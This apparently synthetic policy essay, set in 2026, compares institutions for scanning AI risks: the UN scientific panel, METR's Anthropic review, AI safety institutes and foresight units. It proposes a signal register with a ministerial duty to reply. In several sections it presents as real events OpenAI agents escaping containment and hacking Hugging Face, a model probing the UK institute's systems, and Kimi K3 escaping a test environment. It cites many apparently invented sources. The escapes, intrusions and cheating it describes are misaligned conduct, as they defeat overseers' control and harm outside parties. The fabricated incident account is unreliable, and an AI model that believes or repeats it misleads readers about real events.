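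The panel's most useful point for horizon scanning is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The brief came far too late to help anyone defend a computer network, but it reached world leaders as they gathered in New York for the General Assembly, when they could discuss it together.

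Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's account of the cause in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the models behaved as one would expect after OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced the rules weakly. In their view, the panel treats corporate failure as a technical mystery and gives too little attention to legal liability. They also object that the panel calls words such as "cheat" and "try" only shorthand for behaviour, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group.

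OpenAI's own account supports much of this criticism. The company had switched off safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution, and failed to pass on what its staff saw in May. The panel acknowledged the company's part, saying in its press release that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked". But it is hard to blame OpenAI alone, because the UK institute saw similar behaviour from a rival's model. Even if governments hold a company liable, they still need to know why its models behaved as they did.

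### Those who published little

The US centre seems to have published nothing about the breach, even though models from OpenAI, an American company, had attacked another company. The centre had lost its director that month and had reportedly been ordered not to publish test findings. It may have advised officials privately. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary about the centre's lack of leadership. He mentioned a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, but not OpenAI's models, perhaps because his committee focuses on China.

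The *International AI Safety Report* seems not to have published an update on the breach, although its team had created short updates for sudden changes like this. Bengio responded instead as co-chair of the UN panel, so governments got an assessment from him that the report's advisers and reviewers had not examined.

Public responses from foresight units are also hard to find. The British office may have covered the breach in one of its confidential briefs. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the breach dated 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), with an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. The entry helps researchers count incidents but does not assess what governments should examine next.

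### How much one breach can test

A breach is a good test of how quickly institutions respond, because both the breach and the responses have dates. It is a poor test of how wide a range of changes they can notice, because security staff have alarms for intrusions but not for a slow fall in the hiring of young workers. The UN panel and the foresight units might do much better than a testing institute at noticing that kind of change, but the July events provide no evidence either way.

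Hindsight also makes the warnings look better than they were. A search of old reports will find a sentence about disobedient agents, but a fair assessment would also count the warnings that did not come true. None of the institutions has published a review of its past warnings like the one conservation scientists made of theirs.

The case is also unusual because the public heard about it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, points out that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while those that stay inside a laboratory can remain secret (cited in CNAS, 2026). If OpenAI's agents had attacked only OpenAI, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect, and the signs that staff saw in May might never have become public.

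## Can one institution be independent, expert and fast, or must several share the work?

None of the five candidates combines wide coverage with independence, expertise and speed. The table compares their records up to December 2026.

| Candidate | Coverage | Independence | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Any subject, but mostly on request | Strong towards president and industry, weak on budget | High, with power to demand documents | 18 months or more for a full study |
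| AI safety institutes | Deep on models, thin elsewhere | Weak towards ministers, reliant on companies for access | High, with some unreleased models | Weeks for one model |
| International AI Safety Report | Good on capabilities and harms | Strong on content, reliant on British support | Broad, but published evidence only | Yearly |
| UN scientific panel | Wide, but no military AI | Strong on content, unclear on donors | Broad, but published evidence only | Yearly, with occasional briefs |
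| Foresight units | Wide, but weak on models and developers | Mostly weak towards ministers, free of companies | Generalist | Weekly scans in Britain, slower elsewhere |

A government could try to build a sixth body that combines the best features from every column, but some of those features conflict. Companies share secrets on conditions that limit what the body can publish. Outside review makes findings more reliable but delays them. A body that answers requests has a ready audience for its work but less time to investigate questions nobody has asked.

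### Access and the right to publish

METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows the benefits and drawbacks of close access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where their combined hours equalled those of about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Six METR employees also received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

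METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the field that outsiders see least. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measure was an index of model capabilities, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, that figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

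Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that the company had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

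There are reasons to be suspicious of METR's assessments of Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in how fast people think it is moving, and METR needs its goodwill for the next assessment. A company could also describe an embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial test, but anyone who works on a company's premises with its equipment depends on it operationally to some degree.

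METR has nevertheless published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, it found that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

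Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two, and said this was more likely too high than too low but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers who had only the public report could not have noticed the difference.

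The redactions therefore seem to have limited METR's ability to prove its conclusions more than its freedom to reach them. That still matters, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second evaluator would be most useful then.

Legal powers would ease this conflict but not remove it. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, and a revived congressional office could use its old subpoena power, so neither would have to bargain for access. Both would still have to protect trade secrets, and the public might see little more than it does now. But ministers and legislators could read the full evidence, not just what the company chose to share.

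In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) suggested another remedy, in which trusted intermediaries would collect companies' data and filter, combine or anonymise it before publication. They thought AI safety institutes were well placed for this role but did not work out the details. The METR case suggests that the most important detail is who decides what is sensitive. An official or judge with access to the full text could settle disputes, so that companies would not have the final say on what stays secret.

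### How much changes while a report is in preparation

Outside reviewers catch mistakes, but AI keeps changing while they work. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple during a six-month review.

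| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, for a quarterly brief | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| One year, for an annual report | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Two years, for a long study | 6.7 | About 100 times |

In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, they would reach about 270 hours after one year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and about 2,700 hours after two, which is well over a year of work. On that trend, a study commissioned in November 2026 and published two years later would describe models that reached about a hundredth as many hours as the models its readers used.

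If an annual report's evidence is already two months old on publication, it will be 14 months old when the next edition appears. That is almost four doublings, or nearly fifteenfold growth. Briefs published every three months would be less than one doubling apart, so each one's findings about capabilities would still be roughly right when the next replaced it.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 percent, horizons would grow between 8- and 13-fold in a year. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

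Other measures rise more slowly. The UN panel's range for software tasks has the length of tasks that models can complete growing three to eight times a year, and the UK institute's 2025 figure for cyber tasks is just under three times. Even at the cyber rate, models would be completing tasks eight times as long by the end of a two-year study.

None of these figures represents the whole field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems to show that a tenfold increase in task length does not always bring the same increase in difficulty. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are far beyond that range, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with the early years than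 on projections for the next year.

Progress is also fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the work in a ministry, a court or a newspaper is more like these tasks than like coding.

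Work inside companies is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converted scores from a different index to get the projections. But a gap that large is a good reason for a minister not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

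Several of the six fields change much more slowly than model capabilities. Employment figures take months to collect, data centres take years to build, and governments needed almost a year to turn the agreement on a UN panel into a resolution. A two-year study of how hospitals adopt AI could still be useful when published, because hospitals change their routines slowly, but a two-year study of cyberattacks would be out of date. A single institution with one timetable would be too slow for some fields or too rushed for others.

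Scanners can also publish twice so that review doesn't delay the first report. They would first issue a short, dated note saying what someone has seen and who has checked it, then publish a reviewed study of the few cases that deserve one.

### Requests and breadth

The Office of Technology Assessment moved from scanning to answering committee requests because people read what they have asked for. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is under similar pressure today. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists 15 jobs that the White House's AI Action Plan gave the centre, on top of six from the commerce secretary. They include testing Chinese models for political bias, helping to write standards for secure data centres and organising a hackathon. The centre had between 20 and 30 full-time employees.

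Each job is defensible, but people are waiting for all of them, so a busy manager will first postpone a note about a development that no official has heard of. More staff would help only until the requests grew to fill their time.

A firmer solution is to reserve some people for the search and forbid their managers to lend them out. Only a few would be needed. In *Building Anticipatory Capacity with Strategic Foresight in Government*, the OECD describes three designs it drew up for Ireland. In the smallest, one or two people at the centre of government advise departments on request. In the middle one, three or four people also produce work for the whole government. In the most developed, two or three central staff support a trained contact in every department. The OECD judges that only this design allows a fast response across government in a crisis. It also needs fewer central staff than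 the middle design, because the departments do more of the work.

### How separate are the scanners?

If no single institution can do everything, several might cover for one another's weaknesses, but only if they don't all have the same ones. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the two assessments draw on many of the same studies, including work on METR's measure of task length. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for Bengio's report, and the UN panel extended a similar trend in July.

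METR's website also lists a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, membership of a NIST consortium and technical assistance to the European AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and free use of their models. A minister who hears from the UN panel, Bengio's report and a national institute that AI is progressing faster might take these as three separate findings, when all three could be based on the same set of software tasks.

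There is a good case that the overlap is harmless. Pouget and colleagues recommended that two international assessments share advisers, experts or staff so that each would know what the other was doing. Bengio cannot impose his views on the UN panel, which has 39 other members, and the panel's report covers many subjects that his other team left out. Reliable measurements are scarce, and a second, worse chart of progress would mostly add confusion. Other researchers can check METR's chart, as Fithian and ErnestScribbler did.

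In those checks, both researchers reanalysed METR's approach to measuring tasks, so neither could find out what results a completely different set of tasks would have produced. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could change the estimated doubling time, and had to ask METR for the data.

Sharing sources does less harm to an assessment than to a scan. Two teams that summarise the same research ought to read the same papers, and agreement between them is useful to governments. But a scanner's worst failure is to miss something, and people who read the same sources tend to miss the same things. Suppose each of two scanners misses one important development in three. If their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only one in nine. If they share all their sources and contacts, and so miss the same developments, together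 they will still miss one in three.

Governments could reduce the problem cheaply by requiring every warning to name its original source. Readers could then see whether three warnings came from three observations or one. It would also help if at least one scanner worked mainly from other material, such as job advertisements, company accounts, court records and regular surveys of specialists in countries that AI companies rarely study.

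### Proposals for dividing the work

After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, that no single process could satisfy all the demands on it. Including many countries wins political support but slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out what companies know.

One proposal calls for two reports. Governments and scientists would write a broad UN report over several years, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, and another organisation would host it permanently. Under the proposal, if the world could have only one report, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most practical choice.

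They also rated three possible hosts for the yearly report:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a body of scientific organisations | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

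No host scored well on everything, which supports the paper's main argument. The institutes looked resistant to political disputes in 2024, but that rating is out of date because the Trump administration has since intervened in the American centre's leadership and publications.

Governments did not follow the Carnegie proposal. Scientists write the UN panel's report every year without government approval, so it resembles the proposal's second report more than its first. Bengio's report continues without a permanent host institution. Independent scientists therefore produce two yearly assessments, and governments help write neither.

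Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN process might lose the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The American vote against the panel fits that warning, but it is weak evidence because a government that opposed the panel might also have blocked every sentence that needed its consent.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, has a plan for the United States alone. It argues that a small office tracking the growth of computing power could have foreseen today's shortage of electricity for data centres years earlier. It wants the US centre to become, among other things, a "frontier analysis unit" that would:

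- receive voluntary, confidential reports from American AI companies about where the technology is going
- help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about AI in rival states
- send a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the president's national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of certain congressional committees

Congress would give the centre between $50 million and $100 million a year. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio created in 2025, would add expertise on how adversaries use new technology. Congress would protect both bodies by law.

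This is the best recent plan for getting findings to the right people. A quarterly report suits the pace at which model capabilities change, and the plan names its readers but does not require them to reply. It concentrates on competition with rivals, so its reports would cover harm to workers or children only by accident. The institute would also ban the centre from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and it objects to earlier guidance on harmful bias in AI. Under that ban, the centre might hesitate to report that a hiring system was rejecting qualified people because of their race. The UN panel has a similar gap because its mandate excludes military AI.

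Under the plan, the same small centre would also be a "front door" for companies that want help from the government, including less regulation. Staff who help a company solve its problems would find it harder to report its failings.

*Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (Global Observatory, 2025) describes a cheaper international design, in which national governments would collect and analyse most of the data on AI risks. The UN would supply a common framework, combine the national reports and ask for more information where necessary. The World Health Organization watches for epidemics in this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses national self-assessments of nuclear risk.

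Having governments report to the UN on a common form would save the UN money and could draw on knowledge of local conditions that no central team has. But many governments lack the staff to produce such reports on AI, and states are unlikely to describe their own military projects candidly. A common form also collects answers only to the questions printed on it, so it would need space for anything else countries want to report, and someone to read it.

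*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), which predates the UN panel, proposes dividing the work among a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint research project on safety. Only the commission resembles a horizon scanner. Companies may speak more freely to it if it is separate from the standards organisation and cannot penalise them.

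AI companies have begun to divide the work themselves. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Outside evaluators could fill the largest gap in the table, since none of the five candidates regularly sees what developers do internally. But because the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms, the evaluators can supply evidence to a public scanner and should not replace it.

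### A wide scan with a duty to reply

Parts of these proposals fit together. The following arrangement for one country is a sketch that uses mostly existing bodies:

1. Three or four people in a central team search all six fields every week. Each department, and the national testing institute if there is one, names a contact who sends the team anything odd.
2. Every quarter the team gives officials a register of no more than ten signals. Each entry has a date, an original source and a description of what would show that the signal was right. A specialist can enter a signal that colleagues doubt, provided that he or she signs it.
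3. The team orders a close study when two unrelated sources report the same thing, when a source with direct access reports it, or when the possible harm would be hard to undo.
4. The body with the right expertise does the study within two months. A testing institute would take a question about models, the statistics office one about jobs, and the defence ministry's foresight staff one about foreign armed forces.
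5. A named minister or senior official replies in writing within a month, choosing to act, to wait or to reject the finding, and gives a reason. A committee of the legislature receives the register and the replies.
6. After a year the team publishes the register, except for genuine secrets, and reports which signals came true and which important developments it missed.

The first four steps are Etzioni's mixed scanning, and the fifth is there because warnings often go unused. The OECD cites research on Germany by Priebe, Veit and Warnke, who found that setting up and funding foresight units does not by itself lead to forward-looking policy. They describe the link between foresight and decisions as "loose coupling". A duty to reply strengthens that link at one point and leaves the decision with the minister.

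The central team could check its signals against the settled evidence in the yearly assessments by Bengio's team and the UN panel. Both groups could in turn use the published registers as a list of things to investigate.

At worst, a signal could wait three months for the next register, two for a study and one for a reply. Task length would roughly triple in those six months, so urgent signals should go to the minister at once.

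This arrangement would have had mixed results in the summer of 2026. It would have missed the signs OpenAI's staff saw in May, because no law required the company to report them. But the UK institute's contact could have entered the alert about a model that tried to get into the institute's own systems, and the minister would have had to decide whether to warn other testers. A law requiring developers to report serious internal incidents would improve this part of the scan more than hiring more analysts would.

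### Cost, duplication and false alarms

The search itself is cheap; the conservation scientists had a budget of £9,000 a year. Close studies cost more. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, so a dozen such studies a year would need about six full-time experts. Even at $250,600 each, the highest salary the America First Policy Institute gives for federal executives, their pay would total about $1.5 million, before computing and overheads.

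Recruiting experts could be harder than securing funding. The institute puts median pay for software engineers at leading AI companies above $500,000, and most government technical jobs have a lower pay cap than executive ones. It proposes a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. This would work well for short studies, but reservists could not fairly study their own employers or their employers' closest rivals.

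Institutions that compete for money risk duplicating each other's work. Oweke describes UN agencies that fight over mandates as donations shrink, lobby governments to strengthen their own positions and give self-serving advice about the rules. With a shared register, each institution could at least see what the others were studying. Governments should still accept some overlap. A second search costs little and makes it less likely that something will be missed. A second close study is expensive, but makes sense when a government may do something drastic based on the first, such as ordering a company to switch off a model.

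False alarms are the most serious objection, because officials stop reading a scanner's reports if it is usually wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that the register contains 40 signals in a year and that four of them matter. The rules for close study pick out three of those four and nine of the other 36. The experts then carry out twelve studies, of which three are useful. Each useful result takes about two years of one person's work, and the minister reads twelve reports instead of 40 rumours. That is worth the effort if even one of the three gives a few months' notice of a danger like the July breach.

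In this example, the rules miss one important signal in four, and nobody would know which until later. If the team loosened the rules to catch the missed signals, the number of useless studies would rise quickly, because unimportant signals far outnumber important ones.

Officials could also undermine the system. A minister who must answer every warning may ask the team to send fewer, or reply each time that the department is monitoring the situation. The OECD advises governments to keep foresight teams independent enough to challenge assumptions, and to secure senior decision-makers' support for them. A team that challenges its sponsors too often can lose that support. Special committees on the future are often short-lived. Sweden's KOMET, for example, operated only from 2018 to 2020.

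Publishing the register after a year would give both the team and ministers a reason to act responsibly. The team could not quietly drop its bad predictions, and a minister who had answered a warning only by promising to monitor the situation would have to explain that reply to the legislature if the warning came true.
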